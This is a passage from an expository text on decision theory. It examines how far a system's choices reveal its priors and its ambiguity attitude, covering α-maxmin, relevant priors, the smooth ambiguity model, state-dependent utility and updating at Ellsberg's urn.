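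If the observer can't see or control the order of search, and it varies at random, the person will sometimes take B and sometimes D when both are available. The small-improvement test distinguishes this behaviour from indecision. Renovating D doesn't make the person choose it more often, even over an otherwise identical unrenovated flat, because both are already good enough. An indecisive person would always take the renovated flat over the unrenovated one.

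An observer can sometimes learn much more from lotteries. Suppose we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the traveller from earlier accepts any lottery with an expected utility of at least 0.6. We offer lotteries one at a time, and the traveller can refuse each one. If the other outcome is Amsterdam, the traveller accepts any lottery with at least a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, or at least an 80 per cent chance of Bangkok. The lotteries with exactly those chances are both at the threshold, so Bangkok's utility must be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A single threshold is therefore enough to measure utility, provided the system applies it to expected utility.

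Another satisficer might classify each city as acceptable or not, and require a 60 per cent chance of an acceptable one. If Cardiff and Bangkok are both acceptable, this traveller accepts either lottery when it offers at least a 60 per cent chance of the city. The same calculation would give the two cities equal utility, although the traveller may like Cardiff much more.

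## Whether the recovered prior set is a belief or an attitude

Recovering a system's prior set requires correctly guessing its decision rule, much as measuring a satisficer's utilities requires correctly guessing how it applies its threshold. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if a system ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across a set of priors, only one closed, convex set fits its choices. But a different set can fit the same choices under a different rule. The recovered set may therefore reflect what the system considers possible, how cautious it is, or both.

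### Different prior sets behind the same choices

The α-maxmin rule, which goes back to work by Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, averages an act's worst case and best case over a prior set *C*:

*V*(*f*) = α · min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + (1 − α) · max over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

Here α is the weight on the worst case. With α = 1 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and with α = 0 only the best case counts.

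In Ellsberg's urn, black is again state 1, red state 2 and yellow state 3. One bettor considers every prior with *p*₂ = 1/3, so *p*₁ can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and puts a weight of 3/4 on the worst case and 1/4 on the best. This bettor values the bet on black at 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. A second bettor follows the pure maxmin rule with *p*₁ between 1/6 and 1/2, and also values the bet at 1/6.

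Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, use this pair to show that choices can't separate the weight from the prior set. For an act with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ in the three states, both rules give

*V* = 1/2 · min(*u*₁, *u*₃) + 1/3 · *u*₂ + 1/6 · max(*u*₁, *u*₃).

The first bettor thinks there may be no black balls, but is only moderately cautious. The second has ruled that out and is as cautious as the rule allows. They make the same choices, so the first bettor satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms without being a pure maxmin bettor.

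Other combinations work too.

| Weight on the worst case | Range of *p*₁ | Value of the bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 7/8 | 1/9 to 5/9 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/6 |

If the range extends a distance *h* on either side of 1/3, the bet is worth 1/3 − (2α − 1)*h*. Choices determine the product (2α − 1)*h*, but not α or *h* separately.

*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2020) gives the general condition under which different combinations of weight and prior set are equivalent. Suppose two systems have the same utility, weights α₁ ≤ α₂ that are both above 1/2, and prior sets *C*₁ and *C*₂ with more than one member each. They make the same choices exactly when *C*₁ is the set of all points γν + (1 − γ)ν′, where ν and ν′ are in *C*₂ and γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1). Each of these points lies on the line from ν′ through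 ν, at or beyond ν, so *C*₁ is a stretched version of *C*₂. For the two bettors, γ is 3/2. A similar result holds for weights below 1/2, and we can always infer from choices which side of 1/2 the weight is on.

If the observer knows the weight, and it isn't 1/2, the prior set is unique. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, shows that the weights that fit a given system form a closed interval. Away from 1/2, the weight in the interval closest to 1/2 corresponds to the largest prior set, which always contains a prior that gives some possible event a probability of zero. In the urn example, that weight is 3/4, where *p*₁ reaches 0, and a lower weight would require negative probabilities.

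This affects how we read estimates of α. Dembo and colleagues find that the best-fitting weight for most people is just above 1/2, which suggests mild aversion to ambiguity. But they treat every split of black and yellow as possible. A weight of 0.55 over all splits gives the same choices as pure maxmin with *p*₁ between 0.30 and 0.37, so someone making those choices could be extremely cautious and almost sure of an even split.

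At exactly 1/2, the bettor values black and yellow at 1/3 each and makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer with a uniform prior. An observer therefore could not tell from the choices that the bettor knows nothing about the split between black and yellow.

Sometimes choices fix both the weight and the set. Suppose the proportions of the urn's three colours are completely unknown, and a bettor puts weight 3/4 on the worst case over all priors and 1/4 on the best. A bet on any one colour is worth 1/4, but a half-and-half mixture of two such bets is worth only 1/8, because its best case is 1/2. This bettor dislikes the hedge, so no maxmin representation exists. No other weight fits either. A lower weight would need a larger set, but the set already contains every prior. A higher weight would need a smaller set that stretches into the triangle of all priors, but this kind of stretching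 never produces a triangle.

### Relevant priors

Another approach is to look for a prior set without assuming a particular rule. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, do this by building on work by Klaus Nehring and on a 2004 paper by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci. They call a closed, convex set *D* of priors relevant if it meets two conditions:

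1. If *f* has at least as high an expected utility as *g* under every prior in *D*, the system ranks *f* at least as high as *g*.
2. No smaller set will do. For every non-empty, closed, convex set *D*′ strictly inside *D*, there are acts *f* and *g* such that *f* is at least as good under every prior in *D*′, but the system strictly prefers *g*.

The first condition isn't enough alone, since the set of all priors meets it for any monotonic system. The second removes priors that make no difference.

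For both bettors at the urn, the relevant priors are those with *p*₁ between 1/6 and 1/2. We can't drop any of them. For example, if we dropped the priors with *p*₁ below 1/4, all the remaining priors would favour the bet on black over a wheel with a 1/5 chance of winning, but both bettors choose the wheel.

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi prove that a system has exactly one set of relevant priors if its preferences are complete, transitive, monotonic and non-degenerate, follow expected utility on constant acts, and meet a continuity condition. They don't assume certainty independence or uncertainty aversion, so the result covers maxmin, α-maxmin and variational preferences, along with many systems that like ambiguity in some choices and dislike it in others. As with variational preferences, the system's unambiguous preferences determine this same set.

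An observer can use unambiguous preferences to test whether a single prior *p* is relevant. For each act, the observer finds the best lottery that the system unambiguously ranks below the act. The prior is relevant if and only if that lottery's utility never exceeds the act's expected utility under *p*.

We can't tell from the relevant set whether a system likes or dislikes ambiguity. A third bettor at the urn considers every split possible but puts only 1/4 of the weight on the worst case. This optimist values the bet on black at 1/2 instead of 1/6, yet has the same relevant priors as the two cautious bettors.

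The set also doesn't include everything the system considers possible. With a weight of exactly 1/2, the only relevant prior is the uniform one, even if the bettor has every split in mind. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi accept this consequence. By "relevant" they mean relevant to behaviour, so a system that behaves as if it had one prior has one relevant prior.

Multiplier preferences show how much the set of relevant priors can differ from the system's opinion. If utilities can be arbitrarily large and the reference prior rules out no state, every prior is relevant for every finite θ. A system that almost completely trusts its best guess therefore has the same relevant set as one that hardly trusts it. If utilities are bounded, the set depends on the bounds. With two states, an even reference prior and θ = 1, the relevant probabilities of the first state run from 0.27 to 0.73 when utilities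 lie between 0 and 1, and from almost 0 to almost 1 when utilities lie between 0 and 10. The system's view of the two states is the same in both cases, and only the available prizes differ.

### The smooth model

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model with separate places for belief and attitude. The system has several probability distributions *Q* in mind, which we can call its models, and it gives each one a weight μ(*Q*). It ranks acts by

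*V*(*f*) = Σ_Q μ(*Q*) · φ( E_Q[*u*(*f*)] ).

The weights μ are a belief about which model is correct, and the increasing function φ represents the system's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the system maximizes expected utility under the weighted average of its models. If φ is concave (it flattens as utility rises), the system dislikes acts whose expected utility varies across models.

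Suppose a bettor at Ellsberg's urn gives equal weight to two models, in which the probability of black is 1/6 and 1/2, and φ is the square root. The bet on red has an expected utility of 1/3 in both models. The bet on black is equivalent to a sure utility of only 0.31, because ((√(1/6) + √(1/2))/2)² ≈ 0.31. Likewise, "black or yellow" is equivalent to a sure utility of 2/3 and "red or yellow" to 0.66, so the bettor makes the usual choices. Unlike a maxmin bettor, this bettor has no single worst prior that applies to a whole range of acts, because φ is smooth.

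The relevant priors can depend on both μ and φ, even though μ seems to represent the system's belief and φ its attitude. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi give an example with two states and two equally weighted models, where utility equals money and payoffs can't be negative. One model gives the first state probability 3/4 and the other gives it 1/4. If φ is exponential, φ(*t*) = −exp(−*at*), the relevant priors are all the weighted averages of the two models, whatever the value of *a*. If φ is a power function, φ(*t*) = *t*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), the weight on either model can only range from 1/(1 + 3^γ) to 3^γ/(1 + 3^γ), so a more ambiguity-averse system, with a higher γ, has more relevant priors.

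The two forms differ because the exponential function depends on the difference between an act's expected utilities in the two models, and this difference has no upper bound. The power function depends on their ratio, which can't exceed 3 here because neither model gives a state more than three times the probability the other does.

Ann, Bob and Chloe each have a power function and divide their wealth between spending now and saving. Each unit saved pays 1.2 in the first state and 0.9 in the second.

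| | Probability of state 1 in the two models | γ | Relevant probabilities of state 1 | Share of wealth saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.75 and 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Bob | 0.75 and 0.25 | 3 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Chloe | 0.72 and 0.28 | 3 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.65 |

Bob saves less than Ann and differs from her only in γ. But he also has more relevant priors, which Ghirardato and Siniscalchi interpret as perceiving more ambiguity. They adjusted Chloe's models so that her relevant priors match Ann's. On their reading, only the gap between Ann and Chloe, which is about half as large, is purely a matter of attitude. If we instead take the models themselves to be the beliefs, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs and Chloe's differ, so the whole gap between Ann and Bob is a matter of attitude.

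Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's method for identifying μ and φ uses bets on which model is correct as well as ordinary acts. Even then, the strength of ambiguity aversion depends on the unit of utility. With an exponential φ, doubling every utility and halving *a* leaves all choices unchanged.

### Changing what the system is told

An experimenter who controls the information about an urn can see how the revealed prior set changes with that information. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) models a system that ranks pairs, each of an act and an announced set of possible priors. For instance, the system can compare a bet on black from an urn with a known 50–50 split to the same bet from an urn with an unknown split. The paper's axioms imply that the system follows the maxmin rule over priors it selects from the announced set. How it selects them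 represents its attitude to imprecise information.

Under some further axioms, the system shrinks the announced set towards its centre by a fixed factor ε. If ε = 1, it uses the whole set, and if ε = 0, it maximizes expected utility under the central prior. For Ellsberg's urn, the announcement allows *p*₁ to be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bettor whose revealed range is 1/6 to 1/2 has halved the announced range, so ε = 1/2.

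Suppose we now announce that between 15 and 45 of the 90 balls are black, so the probability of black is between 1/6 and 1/2. A bettor with ε = 1/2 shrinks this range to between 1/4 and 5/12, and values the bet on black at 1/4. A fully cautious bettor who had believed in the range from 1/6 to 1/2 all along would still value it at 1/6. The second announcement therefore lets us distinguish two bettors who made identical choices after the first.

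A value of 1/4 doesn't distinguish shrinking from α-maxmin, since a bettor who puts weight 3/4 on the worst case over the announced range also arrives at 1/4. Distinguishing them requires a richer urn, such as one with three colours in unknown proportions. Under shrinking with ε = 1/2, a bettor values a bet on one colour and an even mixture of two such bets equally, at 1/6. The α-maxmin bettor values them at 1/4 and 1/8.

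The method can also compare systems with different utilities. One system is at least as averse to imprecision as another exactly when, for every announcement, its selected set contains the other's. However, the method requires the system to believe the announcements. A bettor who suspects that the experimenter is lying may use priors outside the announced set, which the axioms rule out.

*Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) studies a broader class of rules that also combine a cautious and an optimistic evaluation with weights α and 1 − α. Frick and colleagues describe a related model by Hill in which the observer makes the prizes imprecise, so that an act can deliver a lottery known only to belong to a stated set. In the α-maxmin case, we could offer a wheel whose chance of winning is known only to be between 0 and 2/3. If the bettor values it at 1/6, then α = 3/4, which we can use to work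 out the prior set for the urn. This assumes that the bettor is equally cautious about imprecise wheels and unfamiliar urns.

### Repeating the draw

Suppose someone is equally willing to bet on heads or tails. They may know that the coin is fair, or they may think it is biased 60–40 but have no idea in which direction. We can't tell which from their bets on one toss. We can tell by offering them a bet that about half of a very long series of tosses will be heads, since they would be almost sure to win it in the first case and almost sure to lose it in the second.

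Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo (2011), in *Relevance and Symmetry*, turn this idea into a general method. They consider an infinite series of trials and assume that the system is indifferent to the order of the trials on which a bet depends, even when we mix the bet with any other act. They call a long-run frequency irrelevant if a bet on it, or on any frequency close enough to it, is worth the same to the system as a sure loss, whatever else the system holds.

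The method tests only whether a bet on a frequency ever has value, not how much value it has. Klibanoff and colleagues argue that a change in tastes can alter that amount but not whether the bet ever has value. In an α-maxmin model with a finite set of possible frequencies, the method recovers exactly that set, whatever the weight α.

Suppose we draw repeatedly from the two bettors' urn, replacing the ball each time, and offer a bet that black's long-run frequency will be 0.6, which means that 54 of the balls are black. The bettor who considers every composition possible and puts weight 3/4 on the worst case values this bet at 1/4. The maxmin bettor, who considers only compositions with 15 to 45 black balls, gives it no value, alone or in any mixture. For frequencies inside that range, the observer has to use mixtures, because a maxmin bettor gives no value to a bet on any single frequency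 alone but gives it some value as a hedge alongside a bet against that frequency.

Klibanoff and colleagues describe their set as an approximation to belief "from below", because it leaves out how likely the system finds each frequency. They describe Ghirardato and Siniscalchi's set as an approximation "from above", because it can include tastes as well as beliefs. In their setting, the first set determines the second only if every frequency that ever matters can receive full weight in the evaluation of some act. With more than one possible frequency, α-maxmin preferences meet this condition only when α is 0 or 1. Ann's and Bob's power functions meet it. If they could bet on long-run frequencies, Ann and Bob would have the same relevant priors by either definition, and the difference in the table would disappear.

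In practice, nobody can settle a bet on an endless series. A long finite series would distinguish frequencies that are far apart, but the observer must also be confident that the system regards the trials as interchangeable. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest that the series can also serve as a thought experiment about a single trial, but then the observer must again ask the system what it would do.

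### Asking which choices the system is sure of

Frick and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only one urn and one draw. They keep the two rankings of Gilboa and colleagues. The uncontroversial ranking still follows the unanimity rule, but forced choices now follow the α-maxmin rule, with the same utility and prior set. If the observer knows both rankings, the weight α and the prior set are unique, provided the set has more than one member.

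In the urn example, both bettors are indifferent between the bet on black and a wheel with a 1/6 chance of winning. But the bettor who considers every split possible is unsure how the bet compares with any wheel whose chance is between 0 and 2/3, while the maxmin bettor is unsure only between 1/6 and 1/2. Once we know the first bettor's range, we can solve 1/6 = (1 − α) × 2/3 to get α = 3/4.

The assumption that connects the rankings requires the system to choose *f* over *g* whenever *f* has both more security and more potential, judged by how each act compares with sure lotteries in the uncontroversial ranking. This is weaker than the Caution axiom of Gilboa and colleagues, which forces α to be 1. To find the uncontroversial ranking, an observer could offer the option of changing a choice later for a small fee, which a system that is sure of its choice has no reason to pay.

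The uncontroversial ranking may follow some rule other than unanimity. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, study a system that ranks *f* above *g* if *f*'s worst case and best case are both better than *g*'s. When such a system has to choose, and its choices satisfy certainty independence and the other basic conditions, it also follows an α-maxmin rule. They also show that an observer can recover the original ranking from the choices, but only if the observer already knows the weight.

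The two rules agree whenever one of the options is a sure lottery, so the wheel comparisons give the same prior set under both. But the bettor who considers every split possible can't rank the bets on black and yellow under the unanimity rule, and is indifferent between them under Bardier and colleagues' rule because both bets have the same worst and best cases.

### Whether there is more to belief than relevance

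Ghirardato and Siniscalchi make no distinction between the relevant priors and a "true but unobservable" set behind them. They want to identify the models of the world that affect what the system does, whatever else it may have in mind. Nehring instead treats a decision-maker's beliefs as separate from its preferences over acts. These beliefs are judgements about which events are likelier than others. They can be incomplete, and they have their own set of priors, which may not match the behavioural set.

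The two bettors at the urn give a reason to take the second view seriously. What they considered possible had no effect on any of their earlier choices, but it can affect what they choose after learning something new. Suppose they both learn that the ball isn't yellow, and each updates every prior in their set by Bayes' rule. For the bettor who considered every split possible, the probability of black now runs from 0 to 2/3, and the bet on black is still worth 1/6. For the maxmin bettor, it runs from 1/3 to 3/5, and the bet is worth 1/3. If the alternative is a wheel with a 1/4 chance of winning, the first bettor takes the wheel and the second bets on black. Frick and colleagues give a similar example.

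A defender of the first view can reply that the new choice is also behaviour, so an observer who waits long enough can see the difference. But the observer can infer a prior set from the new choice only by assuming a rule for updating. If the maxmin bettor updated in some other way, they might take the wheel too. An observer doesn't need to know which of the equivalent representations is correct to predict choices while the system's information stays the same. They do need to know once the system learns something new, and they can't work it out from the original choices.

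## When the value of an outcome depends on the state

Even an observer who knows a system's decision rule can infer the wrong beliefs from its choices. All the uniqueness results so far assume that an outcome is worth the same to the system in every state. If this is false, the observer can mistake a state in which outcomes are worth more for one that the system considers more likely.

### Trading probability against value

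Suppose there are two states, and acts pay out units of some good. System A gives each state a probability of 0.5 and values a unit equally in both. System B gives the states probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but values a unit four times as much in state 2. For an act that pays *x*₁ units in state 1 and *x*₂ in state 2, the expected utilities are

- A: 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂
- B: 0.8*x*₁ + 0.2 · 4*x*₂ = 0.8*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂.

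B's number is always 1.6 times A's, so the two systems make the same choices.

An observer can't detect the difference with a roulette wheel. B values a bet of one unit on state 1 at 0.8. A wheel bet that pays one unit with chance *p* has the same chance of paying in either state, so B values it at 1.6*p* and is indifferent between the two bets at *p* = 0.5. The observer would record a belief of 0.5 when B's belief is 0.8. Likewise, in the horse race, the traveller's liking for Cardiff cancels out only if Cardiff is worth the same whichever horse wins.

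The same trick works for any expected-utility maximizer that gives every state a positive probability. If *q* is any other distribution that does so, then

*p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*) = *q*(*s*) · [ *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) ] · *u*(*x*),

so *q* fits the choices if we multiply the utility in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Choices determine only the product of probability and value.

New evidence doesn't help us tell A and B apart either. If both see something that is twice as likely in state 1 as in state 2, A's probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and B's become 8/9 and 1/9. B's weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are then 8/9 and 4/9, which have the same 2:1 ratio as A's. A and B continue to make the same choices however much they learn.

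This matters to someone who wants to know the belief itself, though not for predicting choices between such acts. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines asking a local expert who will win an election. The expert expects a particular candidate to win, but would find the result so disastrous that money would no longer matter. The expert's bets would therefore suggest that the candidate has no chance.

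### Where the axioms assume constant value

In Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, monotonicity introduces the assumption. Two axioms play a similar role in Savage's theory. One is P4, the axiom about bets with different prizes, which multiplier preferences also satisfy. Under the other, P3, a system that prefers getting *x* for certain to getting *y* for certain also prefers getting *x* instead of *y* on any event that matters to it, whatever it gets if the event doesn't happen.

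Wakker and Zank (1999) show in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* that dropping P4 gives a version of expected utility in which an outcome's value can depend on the state. The value functions in this version are enough to predict choices, but they don't separate probability from utility. Hill notes that maxmin expected utility retains P4.

Aumann (1987) made the best-known challenge to the assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what Mr Smith, a surgeon, thinks her chances are. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome, with prizes from $0 to $100. If she lives, *x* dollars are worth *x* to him. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change this.

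| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Value of *x* dollars | His probability that she dies | Probability inferred by Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | None, since P4 fails |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | None, since P3 fails |
| Devastated | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

P4 fails for the cautious husband when he chooses between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if his wife lives and a ball drawn from five has a chosen colour, which has a probability of 1/10. The second wins if she dies. With a $100 prize, the first bet is worth 10 to him and the second is worth 5, so he prefers the first. With a $9 prize, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the second. An observer can at least detect this violation of P4 from his choices.

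The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so each has a state-independent representation, but it gives the wrong belief. The axioms guarantee that we can describe a husband's choices with a constant utility, not that his values are constant. As Baccelli notes, the economist Edi Karni has called constant utility a convention that the axioms don't imply.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives an example with exchange rates, based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a pound is worth one dollar if an event happens and half a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor who cares only about expected wealth in pounds gives the event a probability of 1/2. If the bets pay in dollars, the same bettor prefers to bet against the event, because a dollar is worth two pounds if the event doesn't happen and only one if it does. An observer who assumes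 the dollar has constant value will infer that the bettor gives the event a probability of 1/3. Both representations satisfy the axioms, and an observer can't tell from the choices which currency has constant value for the bettor.

Savage answered Aumann by describing the outcomes more fully, so that Mr Smith receives either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead. This removes the violations of P3 and P4, but the theory then requires acts that deliver "$50 with his wife alive" even if she dies. Baccelli also objects that the fuller description rules out state-dependent value by definition, although economists studying health insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on health.

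### Letting the agent influence the state

In 1961, Jacques Drèze proposed a solution for agents who can affect which state occurs. Suppose an archer can freely choose either a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of hitting a target, and picks whichever is better for the bet. If a fair coin decides whether the archer wins by hitting or by missing, tossing it before the shot gives a 0.8 chance of winning, while tossing it afterwards gives only 0.5. Preferring the early toss is a sign that the archer has some influence over whether the shot hits.

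Suppose an observer suspects that a prize is worth *w* times as much to the archer after a miss. To keep the products of probability and value unchanged, the observer must divide both probabilities of a miss by *w*. The values for a hit and a miss become (0.8, 0.2/*w*) for one way of aiming and (0.2, 0.8/*w*) for the other. The two pairs must have the same total, because otherwise rescaling each pair to sum to 1 would change the relative value of the two ways of aiming. But 0.8 + 0.2/*w* = 0.2 + 0.8/*w* only if *w* = 1, so the archer's choices rule out the rescaling that worked for systems A and B.

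This doesn't help with Mr Smith, who has no influence over the operation. Dreze and Rustichini conclude that observable choices don't identify probabilities in such cases. The agent also needs a wide enough range of probability distributions over the states to choose from. In Baccelli's version of the result, it is sufficient to have as many linearly independent distributions as there are states, provided that each gives every state a positive probability and that switching between them doesn't itself make the agent worse off. In separate work on moral hazard, as economists call this kind of influence, Baccelli argues that influence is not enough in general.

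### Asking about other probabilities

Another approach is to ask what the system would choose if the probabilities were different. Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, use how a system's preferences change when it learns something new about the states' probabilities. Suppose systems A and B learn that a fair coin will now decide the state, and both adopt probabilities of 0.5. A still weighs the two payments equally, but B now gives a unit in state 2 four times the weight of a unit in state 1, so their choices now differ. This works because learning about the coin replaces their old beliefs, whereas ordinary evidence would only adjust them.

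In the version that Baccelli examines, Mr Smith ranks lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery specifies the chance of success, so he doesn't need to estimate it himself. Suppose he says that, with success and failure equally likely, an extra $50 after success is as good as an extra $100 after failure. A dollar is then worth half as much to him if his wife dies. If he is also indifferent between a real bet that pays $50 if the operation succeeds and one that pays $100 if it fails, his own probabilities must be 1/2 and 1/2. This recovers the downhearted husband's belief, which Savage's method gets wrong.

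The theorem assumes that both sets of preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms and agree with each other within each state. It also needs comparisons between lotteries with different chances of success, because preferences at a single imagined chance again yield only products of probability and value. In the extreme case, Mr Smith has to compare having $100 and a wife who is certainly alive with having $0 and a wife who is certainly dead, a choice nobody can offer him. A related method, in which he compares one act given success with another given failure, has the same drawback.

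Even these answers can't reveal how likely the devastated husband thinks his wife is to die. They can show that he is indifferent to money because nothing would matter to him if she died, rather than because he is sure she will live. But any positive probability of her death would fit his preferences.

### Using the best and worst outcomes as a scale

Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, requires neither influence nor hypothetical probabilities. The theory drops monotonicity and assumes only that the system's preference between two outcomes in a state doesn't depend on what it would get in other states. It then finds the best and worst outcomes in each state. One act delivers the best outcome in every state, another delivers the worst, and mixtures of the two replace constant acts in the axioms. If tastes within each state are precise, the system ranks acts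 by

*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*s*, *f*(*s*)),

where *u*(*s*, *x*) is the utility of *x* in state *s*. The general version allows a set of utilities in each state and uses the lowest. The prior set *C* is unique, and so is the utility once we fix its zero and unit.

This works for the ascetic husband. His best act pays $100 if his wife lives and nothing if she dies, and his worst act does the reverse. The gap between the two acts is 100 in both states, so the method correctly gives a probability of 1/3 that she dies.

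But the uniqueness depends on giving the best outcome the same utility in every state, and likewise the worst. For system B, the best act yields the most units available in both states, so the method gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. For the cautious husband, the inferred probability of death depends on the largest prize. It is 0.50 if that prize is $1, 0.09 if it is $100 and 0.01 if it is $10,000, although his belief is 1/2 throughout. Hill's theorem therefore extends the inference to systems that break P3 or P4, but it still assumes that the best and worst outcomes each have the same value in every state.

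### Whether several priors remove the problem

The 2019 paper rejects Baccelli's 2015 view that the problem applies equally to models with several priors, and a two-state example shows why. System C follows the maxmin rule, values a unit equally in both states, and has a prior set in which the probability of state 1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. We can try to imitate C with a system D that values a unit four times as much in state 2 as in state 1, adjusting each prior as we did for A and B.

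| C's prior | C's expected utility | D's prior | D's expected utility | D's divided by C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ | 1.6 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | 2.5 |

Each prior alone gives the same ranking as its partner, but the two ratios differ, and this affects which prior is worst. C finds a bet of one unit on state 1 as good as 0.2 units for certain, while D finds it as good as 0.31, so C would accept 0.25 units for certain instead of the bet and D would refuse. No other set of priors would make the imitation work, because the archer's equation becomes 0.5 + 0.5/*w* = 0.2 + 0.8/*w*, and again *w* must be 1.

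Baccelli's general condition is the same as for influence. No rescaling works if the prior set contains as many linearly independent priors as there are states. Any two different priors are enough with two states, but not with three. For example, the bettor at Ellsberg's urn whose probability for black runs from 1/6 to 1/2 makes the same choices as a bettor who gives red a probability of 1/2 and black anything from 1/8 to 3/8, and who values the prize twice as much if the ball isn't red. Their choices match because their products of probability and value are the same up to a common factor.

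In Hill's theorem, the set of priors is unique even when it contains only one prior, so the theorem doesn't show that ambiguity aversion solves the problem. The theorem also doesn't cover D, because D violates Hill's version of certainty independence. That axiom requires a half-and-half mixture of D's bet on state 1 and a sure unit to be as good as 0.66 units for certain, but D values the mixture at 0.75.

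Baccelli's result also assumes that the value of an outcome in a state doesn't depend on which act delivers it, and that the observer knows the rule is maxmin. Under the rule that divides each expected utility by the system's confidence in the prior, we can choose confidence levels that cancel the unequal ratios in the table. For example, a system with D's priors and values would make exactly C's choices if its confidence were full in (0.5, 0.5), 0.64 in (0.8, 0.2), and changed linearly for the priors in between.

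State-dependent value can also hide the ambiguity that the argument relies on. Suppose Mr Smith follows the maxmin rule, puts the probability of his wife's death anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and values a dollar equally whether she lives or dies. If no prize could offset the loss of her death, the worst prior always gives her death a probability of 0.6. He then ranks every bet by expected utility under that single prior, so an observer sees no ambiguity aversion.

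## Choices over time: updating, consistency and exploitation

An observer who knows a system's utility function, decision rule and prior set can predict its choices until the system learns something new. After that, the observer also needs to know how the system updates, which its earlier choices may not reveal if it violates independence.

### A reversal at the urn

Expected-utility maximizers don't pose this problem. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* attributes this to the sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on what they both give outside some event. An observer can therefore learn how such a system would rank two bets after learning that the event had happened by asking it to rank them in advance, with both bets paying the same amount if the event doesn't happen. The amount doesn't affect the ranking, and the rankings found this way agree with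 Bayes' rule.

The usual choices at Ellsberg's urn violate the sure-thing principle, so a payment that two bets share affects which one is preferred. Suppose a maxmin bettor has priors that all give red a probability of 1/3 and give black anything from 0 to 2/3. At first, the bettor values a ticket on "black or yellow" at 2/3 and a ticket on "red or yellow" at 1/3. The bettor then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' rule. Black's probability still ranges from 0 to 2/3, while red's now ranges from 1/3 to 1. The "black or yellow" ticket is now worth 0 and the "red or yellow" ticket is still worth 1/3, so the ranking has flipped, even though the news ruled out only yellow, on which both tickets would have paid the same.

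The ranking also reverses for the bettor whose range for black is 1/6 to 1/2, because after the news a bet on black is worth 1/3 and a bet on red is worth 2/5.

The bettor could also count the news as evidence against the priors that made it unlikely. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule of this kind called Alpha Cut. It drops every prior under which the news had a probability less than α times its highest probability under any prior in the set. The table shows the result if the first bettor then applies Bayes' rule to the remaining priors.

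| α | Remaining priors (probability of black) | Value of black after "not yellow" | Value of red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 5/12 to 2/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 only | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If α is above 1/2, the bettor still prefers black after the news. All these bettors have the same prior set and rank every act the same way before it, so α is a further unknown that the static representation doesn't contain.

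### What the bettor can give up

Siniscalchi describes two properties of how expected-utility maximizers choose over time. Consequentialism means that a later choice depends only on what can still happen and what the remaining options would yield. Dynamic consistency means that the system carries out the plan it judged best at the start. A system has both properties only if it satisfies the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's preferences violate that principle, so a bettor who has them must give up at least part of one property.

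**Restricting the prior set.** In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed keeping both consequentialism and dynamic consistency for the kinds of news that the system expects. This requires the prior set to be rectangular, which means it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the news with any other prior's probabilities given the news.

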